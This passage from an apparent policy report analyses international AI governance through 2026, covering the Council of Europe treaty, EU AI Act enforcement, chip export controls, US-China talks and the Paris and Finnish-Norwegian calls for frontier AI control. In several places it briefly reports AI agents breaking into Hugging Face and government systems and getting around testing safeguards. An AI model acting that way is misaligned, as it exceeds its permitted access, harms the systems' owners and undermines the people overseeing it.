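Article 25 is relevant to the problem of allies not warning each other. Parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. This would be a legal duty, which the allied institutes' memorandums do not impose. But it has no deadline, and "as appropriate" gives a government wide discretion to share nothing.

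The treaty has wide exemptions. It excludes national defence entirely, and a government need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security clause a "blanket exemption", which is slightly too strong, but in practice each government will mostly judge for itself whether its activities meet those conditions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights. Much of the work on a frontier model before its release would therefore fall outside the treaty, although the duty to exchange information still covers research.

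Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe (2024) treaty, governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a government may either apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would use the AI Act. Companies therefore have duties only under the laws their governments pass, not under the treaty itself. Opinio Juris argues that the resulting uncertainty is serious because private companies do so much of AI development. Stoyanova reviewed the negotiating documents in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* and found that the concrete level of protection fell during the talks.

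Governments also delegate little authority to outside bodies. Each government must set up its own independent oversight body and report to the other parties within two years of joining. Governments settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic authority to decide them.

None of this is in force yet. By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Australia, South Korea and Singapore had not signed. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three. No EU country has signed separately,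 so only 15 of the current signatories could supply them, including Britain, Norway and Switzerland. A waiting period of at least three months follows, so even if four more ratifications had arrived in early December 2026, the treaty could not have taken effect before April 2027.

### How the EU's AI Act works

The AI Act applies in all 27 EU countries and to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. All providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, must document the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

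Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because the EU regards these models as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks. These risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The provider must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

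The code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter makes the duty to report incidents much more specific. For example, a company should normally send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach more than three weeks before it told Australia. But the European rule would probably not have helped Australia, because reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and a breach with so little impact might not count as serious.

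According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories.

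The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

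A developer that fails to report a serious incident can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is more than 3% of turnover, and for this start-up it is 15%. The Commission must set the actual fine in proportion to the offence.

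### What the Commission has done so far

In August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday.

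One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and post-release monitoring. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. Misleading answers can lead to fines.

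In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine or market restriction on any general-purpose model.

Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and a fine imposed without a proper investigation would probably fail in court. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for strict enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

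The Act also has weaknesses that enforcement alone will not fix. In an open letter that Uuk summarised, several civil society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results itself. The Act also mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, but a developer's internal model can cause harm before it reaches any market. This gap may apply to the Hugging Face break-in.

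### One lawmaker rather than an alliance

The ratings below use the same four properties as those for the global layer, and cover the period up to early December 2026.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Nobody | Low | Low | None | Medium: other texts reuse their wording |
| Hiroshima code and reporting framework | Nobody | Low | Medium | None: the OECD publishes reports without certifying them | Medium: 24 reports by late 2025 |
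| Evian statement on AI | Nobody | Low | Low | None | Low: requests for further talks |
| Council of Europe Convention | Governments that ratify, once it is in force | High in form, with wide exemptions | Low | Low | Low: one ratification |
| EU AI Act, duties on advanced models | Companies that sell in the EU | High | Medium in the law, high in the code | High: the Commission investigates and fines, and EU courts can review its decisions | Medium: information requests, no known fines |

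The strongest binding rules in the allied layer are in the European Union's AI Act. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada had no vote on the Act, but it applies to American companies that serve European customers. The agreements that allied governments have negotiated with each other are voluntary, except for a treaty that is not in force.

The Act is good evidence of what European integration can produce, but much weaker evidence that being an American ally leads a country to accept binding AI rules. Nearly all of the EU's 27 member states are American allies, and they did give up some of their freedom to regulate, so there is some basis for calling the Act an agreement among allies. But they gave up that freedom in treaties that long predate modern AI, which created a parliament, an executive and a court able to make and enforce shared law. The G7 and the members of NAAIMES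 have no such shared institutions.

Some allies have passed their own AI laws. South Korea's took effect in January 2026, but its maximum fine is 30 million won (less than €25,000), a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

### The American objection and the European reply

American officials have objected to European technology rules for years. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The objection is also commercial. When the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported. That law is separate from the AI Act, but most of the companies with the heaviest duties under the AI Act are American too. Meta refused to sign the code of practice in July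 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replies that the Act gives "innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. As a concession, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and later, but not the duties on the most advanced models.

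The charge of discrimination has weak support in the Act's text, which applies the same rules to France's Mistral as to OpenAI. The rules do mostly affect American companies, which build most of the leading models. It is harder to judge whether the Act slows innovation, because the Commission has not yet ordered a company to change or withdraw a model. Most of the big American developers signed the code, which suggests that they find it tolerable, though they may also have signed to avoid closer scrutiny. Trump's threats could matter more than any of these arguments if they make the Commission reluctant to impose a large fine.

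The Commission also wants other governments to adopt common rules, which would weaken the complaint that Europe regulates alone. Virkkunen said in November that Brussels was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress but expected it to take time.

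## Does allied cooperation on chips and supply chains count as AI safety?

Most allied cooperation on chips and supply chains does not count as AI safety. Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on technology supply chains, is mainly about economic security, and its texts don't commit members to test models or limit what their companies build. Chip export controls have a better claim, because they make it harder for some countries to train dangerous models. But the strictest controls are American law rather than an agreement among allies, and they don't address models built in the United States.

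Economic security means that a country can get the goods it depends on and that no rival can threaten to cut it off. AI safety means reducing the harm AI could cause, whoever builds it. The two sometimes overlap. For example, a thief who copies a model hurts the owner's business and may also remove the model's safeguards. But a country with a perfectly secure supply of chips could still use them to train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

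### From the launch to the San Francisco Declaration

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. According to VOA, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration with Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs. KBS World's *Pax Silica* also lists Britain. The State Department wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could exploit that reliance to apply pressure. The members planned to cooperate on minerals, chips, data infrastructure and software, and to protect private investment from dumping and overproduction.

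India signed on to Pax Silica in February 2026, and Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026) reported in June that the EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece had joined. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after the June summit. Bean notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and inconsistent in its membership, since it leaves out Canada and Mexico. It does include Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), and Kazakhstan helped found China's WAICO a few weeks later.

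Ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to the text in Tulsa Today, they agreed on the need to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, materials and knowledge essential to AI supply chains. A technology counts as sensitive if "hostile actors" could use it to gain a meaningful military or intelligence advantage or undue economic leverage, or if its misuse could seriously threaten the signatories' security. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems, communications networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

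The State Department proposed five working groups, using "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term for AI since September:

- pro-innovation policy frameworks;
- adoption of AI in key sectors;
- supply-chain cooperation;
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs;
- AI security and resilience.

Three days after the signing, the groups were still proposals. Officials had discussed what they could deliver over the next six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

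Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to A News, which cited the Financial Times. By early December there was no public report that any of them had signed. On 3 December the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Her complaint suggests that the Commission now sees Washington as a source of dependency too, though it doesn't prove that the Commission has changed its mind.

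The ratings below apply the four properties to the San Francisco Declaration as an agreement on AI safety.

| Property | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low | The signatories declare a common understanding and resolve to set up groups, but accept no legal duty |
| Precision | Low | They define two broad categories, but give no list of goods, no list of hostile actors and no deadline |
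| Delegation | None | No outside body can decide whether a signatory has failed to protect something |
| Activity | Low | Pax Silica has held meetings and has a fund, but no known safety work |

The last rating would be higher for economic cooperation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*, Helberg described the fund as a way to use public money. Members reviewed progress on existing projects in San Francisco.

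### How allies control chips

A few allied economies dominate the supply of advanced chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print the finest circuits, a position that Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls a bottleneck. Japanese companies make other essential machines and materials. If all these suppliers refuse to sell, a buyer has few alternatives.

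Each allied government issues export licences under its own law, and no allied body issues them. The governments coordinate partly by matching their lists of controlled goods. In October 2023 the American export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added more chip-making machines to its list, apparently to match recent Japanese and Dutch restrictions, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

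The United States also applies its law to some goods made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more chip-making machines but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which already had their own controls. This gave allies a good reason to adopt similar rules, since they could then keep control of their own licensing.

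These controls mostly covered shipments, so Chinese companies could rent chips in other countries instead of buying them. In January 2025 the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years. He said much of it was for Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

To close this gap, BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate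 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Suppose a data centre in Osaka orders new chips and plans to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese internet company. The rented chips total about 16 million units of processing performance, so the supplier needs an American licence even though Japan is a close ally. If the company rents only 700, the total is about 11.2 million units and this control doesn't apply.

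Chips that a data centre already has can also need authorisation if it later rents them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers must keep records of how data centres check who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. But BIS will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

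The rule also imposes new restrictions on Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, which had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters don't need this licence if they report to BIS every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a further licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Israeli chip designers cannot get the "authorized" status available to designers in closer allies.

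This rule is much more binding and precise than the San Francisco Declaration, but it is not an allied agreement. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it, and there is no public sign that the declaration's other signatories took part.

### Do chip controls make AI safer?

Training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, so limiting access to chips can limit who trains one. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the threshold at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. The November limit is therefore low enough to hamper a company trying to train such a model on rented chips. American officials have also cited safety concerns. In May 2025, BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could support weapons of mass destruction,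 according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

But the November control depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how dangerous its model is. A supplier needs a licence to provide a Chinese company with 1,000 chips for weather forecasting, but the rule does not require a safety test when an American company trains a model with dangerous hacking skills. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website in 2026 came from an American developer, and export controls would not have stopped them. American policy towards China has also been inconsistent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, made it easier to sell some advanced chips directly to China. It is hard to explain both this revision and the November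 control by safety alone.

Chip controls could also support verification. Chips are physical objects made in a few factories, so governments can count them more easily than copies of software. Some proposals for an AI treaty rely on this. The November rule will produce useful records about who owns a data centre's customers, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But knowing who rents a chip doesn't reveal what they train on it, and BIS is not an international inspector.

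The United States has also dropped some of the measures that tied chips most closely to safety. In 2024 it created a scheme to approve foreign data centres in advance, which it said would encourage "responsible use" of advanced chips (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024)). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went further by offering those who accepted certain safety and security measures better access to chips and models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November rule abolished both it and the scheme for approving data centres.

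### What Pax Silica's members want

One phrase in the December 2025 declaration could support counting Pax Silica as safety. Its signatories called trustworthy AI systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", according to the Lithuanian government's *Pax Silica Declaration*. The working group on AI security and resilience could be more useful, for instance by agreeing on how to protect model weights from theft, which would make it harder for criminals to obtain a powerful model and remove its safeguards. During the San Francisco meeting, an Emirati official discussed security for AI models with the president of CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company. But the group has no published plan, and it may deal mostly with protecting AI systems from attackers, not with the harm those systems could do to people.

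The evidence against counting Pax Silica is stronger. In January 2026 remarks published by Hudson Institute, Helberg presented it as part of winning the AI race. He said America had to build the best technology, make its systems the global default and secure its supply chains. The San Francisco text is more defensive, since its signatories mainly want to stop hostile actors from gaining a military or economic advantage. But it covers only threats to supply chains, infrastructure and the signatories' security. It doesn't limit what signatories build or require them to run tests or report AI incidents.

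In June, 35 countries signed a related declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). One of the five proposed working groups would also deal with pro-innovation policy, so Pax Silica could discourage safety rules. So far it has not stopped the EU, which joined in June and began enforcing its rules for the most advanced models in August.

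The San Francisco declaration lacked the safety commitments made in a declaration signed in Paris six days earlier, on 9 November. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. They committed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers also committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. Like the San Francisco declaration, the Paris text is not a treaty, but it plainly addresses the harm AI could cause. The United States signed only the San Francisco declaration. Britain and Japan, two of its closest allies, signed both, so they seem to treat safety and supply chains as separate subjects.

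### China's objection

China objected the day after the San Francisco signing. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "forming exclusive groupings" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The State Department had already said at the December 2025 launch that Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any one country.

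The San Francisco text doesn't name China, and Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, so a country doesn't have to choose between them. But Helberg has talked of a race, and an export rule is aimed mainly at Chinese companies, which makes the American assurance hard to accept in full. Mao's further complaint, that the group divides countries by ideology, is weaker. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies, signed alongside India and Japan, so ties to Washington explain the membership better than shared political values do. Despite the dispute, Washington and Beijing were preparing to discuss AI safety that same week.

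## Which agreements cut across the two layers?

Some agreements on AI safety belong to neither layer. The United States and China have dealt with each other directly since 2024, although they are rivals and most other states have no part in their talks. In autumn 2026, two groups of mostly smaller powers issued declarations on frontier models without the American or Chinese government. These governments have put a good deal more in writing than Washington and Beijing, which have written very little. But Washington and Beijing have authority over the companies that build most of the leading models, and most of the other governments have little power over those companies.

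### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Chinese officials made the same point in their summary of the meeting.

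This is still the clearest commitment the two countries have made on AI, because both governments put it in writing, though in separate statements. It is also narrow, because a human could keep control of the final decision and still depend on AI for everything that informs it. For example, a president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles would have control only in a formal sense. Neither government had said it wanted to hand a launch decision to a machine, so the promise probably required them to give up little. The leaders also spoke of developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which is too vague for anyone to check.

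Xi has met Donald Trump three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) dates their agreement on an AI alert system to September and reports no AI commitment from the May meeting.

According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote after the September summit that the two leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House gave a similar account but called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese ministry kept calling it AI. The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications,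 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Two matching accounts are better evidence than one, since either government could have contradicted the other. But both are statements of intent, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the leaders met.

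The US-China AI dialogue has started, at least according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in a speech on 10 November that the United States had "begun that important work" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but other reports of the speech match its account. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This would be significant because testing methods are also most of what the allied institutes share.

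He said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December there was no public report that the channel was working.

### What an incident channel would need

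If an American company's AI agent broke into the control system of a Chinese power grid during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the American government. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it is unclear how either country would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A prompt call from Washington would help if Beijing believed it.

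Before anyone could make that call, the two governments would need to agree on what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in an AFP report carried by The Straits Times whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. The United States and the Soviet Union settled this definition for nuclear accidents in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident involving a possible detonation that could risk nuclear war. AI incidents are harder to define, because a minor data breach and the start of a serious attack can look the same for the first few hours.

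Getting the information the channel would need may be the harder problem. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that neither country's leading companies currently supply it. No American federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have such laws. The voluntary accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadline for reporting those problems and doesn't require the companies to inform a regulator. A White House task force, which is also not a regulator, is working on ways to report incidents.

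The American government also has limited means of finding problems itself. Delo puts the annual budget of the government's AI testing center at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute. American developers released 59 notable models last year, compared with one from British developers.

China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight of AI among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission and the science ministry. Some of these agencies lack the technical skill to assess an advanced model. Many of the people with that skill work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or internal logs.

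A hotline can only shorten the last step, in which one government warns another. If the OpenAI agent behind the Medicare breach had instead entered a Chinese government website, and OpenAI had been as slow to report it, American officials would have had nothing to tell China over the hotline for almost three months.

### Humans in military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this important, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported it as one of the trip's main achievements. But VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

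The public evidence for the agreement is therefore mostly an interview with one official, Bessent, who described it in two ways. He first said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version is broader and would require a person to take part whenever an AI system chose a target. Under the second, a general could order an attack and leave the choice of every target to the machine. Armed forces on both sides would find the second version much easier to accept.

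According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency said that Xi had called for the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but only weak confirmation of it, because Xi had said nearly the same thing in Washington in September. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him then as wanting AI's development to be "always under human control".

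Trump claimed more than Bessent did. He told reporters that he and Xi would put in place some "joint guardrails", according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), a report for The Epoch Times. He also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The White House did not answer a request for more detail. Trump's remarks are hard to reconcile with his opposition to global regulation of AI, unless he means rules each country would adopt for itself.

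Military plans could soon put the understanding under pressure. In September, Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced a new command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster so that they can act before an adversary does. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Neither plan breaks the understanding as Bessent described it, since a person can approve a recommendation in seconds and still be "involved", which is a good reason to define the word.

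One side could supply a definition through its own law. Frudd reports that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that aim to preserve human accountability and judgement in the American armed forces. Congress has passed neither. Even if both passed, they would bind only the United States, and Chinese officials would have to trust the United States to apply them.

### The Call for Control

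The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN on 21 September 2026. They were responding to warnings from scientists and company executives, and to AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The text, published in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

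- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
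- **UN member states** should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model's capabilities cross a threshold.

The last demand is the most ambitious. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency sends inspectors into nuclear plants under agreements with the states that own them. The leaders behind the Call ask states only to "explore" an institution, and "enable verification" could range from sending inspectors to publishing a manual. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call doesn't create a UN agency, set thresholds or establish a compulsory testing regime. Guterres still urged member states to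 take up the idea, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

The demand on companies is for protocols that include "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make a test mandatory. Each signatory could require testing at home without waiting for anyone else, but the text doesn't commit any of them to do so.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch. They represent 20 states and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Eleven of the states are European, including Germany, Spain and Moldova. The others are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No South American leader signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries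 and the Commission, so another country may have joined overnight, or one of the counts may be wrong.

Reports have also conflicted on whether France signed. France is not on the Finnish president's office's official list, and Hindustan Times names it among the absentees, along with the United States, China and Britain. The official list is the best evidence, so France did not sign at the launch. The Call remained open to further leaders, but President Emmanuel Macron instead prepared his own declaration.

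This membership does not match either layer. Most of the signatories are American allies or close partners, but South Africa fits that description poorly, and Kazakhstan helped found WAICO.

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, considers this approach too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate, while the companies carried on as before. He said the EU and the American government could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking. He expected the reckless behaviour to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies fines in the billions.

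Spielkamp is right about how long a treaty takes, and the Commission is unusually well placed to answer him because it both signed the Call and enforces the AI Act. But enforcement in Europe doesn't replace the proposed institution, because the Commission cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory whose models never reach the European market and has no mandate to summon other governments when a model turns out to be dangerous.

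### The Paris Call

Macron held his meeting on 9 November at the Élysée Palace and online, with about fifty participants. Six countries signed the resulting Paris Call: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All except France had already backed the Call for Control. Ten companies signed too, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, as did four research and civil society groups, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

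More governments have since joined the declaration, including Britain and Japan, which is why the Dutch list has nine governments. The Dutch list also has nine companies, while the Canadian list has ten. Neither the Dutch nor the Canadian government has explained this difference.

The Paris Call's main advantage over the September text is that some companies signed it and accepted commitments themselves, whereas in September governments told absent companies what to do. But Google, Meta and China did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States did not sign either, though Bessent took part in the discussion on its behalf. Washington was therefore willing to discuss the subject with these governments.

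The commitment on evaluation is the most developed. The signatories agreed to create a common framework, a standard format for results, and a public repository that could hold testing tools, risk assessments and stress test results. The framework would focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories see a role for NAAIMES, the allied network, in making results comparable, so they at least do not plan to duplicate it.

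On accountability, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". The effect of this promise depends on what those authorities have established. A company that sells in the EU must already follow the AI Act, so the promise adds little there. It is weakest in the United States, where the largest signatories are based, because federal law there sets far fewer standards and doesn't even require a company to report an incident.

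Incident alerts are the third priority. Macron said after the meeting that everyone had committed to sharing alerts better when something serious goes wrong. The signatories described incident reporting as urgent and wanted "tangible and immediate results". OpenAI's signature matters here because of the Medicare breach. How quickly OpenAI informs a foreign government of its next serious incident will be the most useful early sign of whether the promise has changed anything.

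The signatories have published differing texts. The French version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among the areas of consensus, along with incident reporting and risk management. The version on the Canadian prime minister's website omits the word. This may be a drafting slip, since each government published its text on the day of the meeting. But verification is a sensitive word, because companies and governments that agree to it may have to let someone check their work.

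The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Such a limit might be a level of hacking ability above which all companies agree not to release a model. Without one, signatories could evaluate a model by the same method, publish the results in the same format and still disagree about whether to release it.

CeSIA's criticism is fair, although a declaration with strict limits would probably have attracted fewer companies. Governments can hardly agree on a limit before they can measure what it limits, and a common evaluation framework would give them comparable measurements. That was a stronger defence of the signatories' approach in 2024, when ministers in Seoul first planned to identify thresholds for severe risks. Two and a half years later, a smaller and more like-minded group has again agreed to work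 on measurement.

### Powers without text, and text without powers

The ratings below use the same four properties as those for the two layers and cover the period up to early December 2026.

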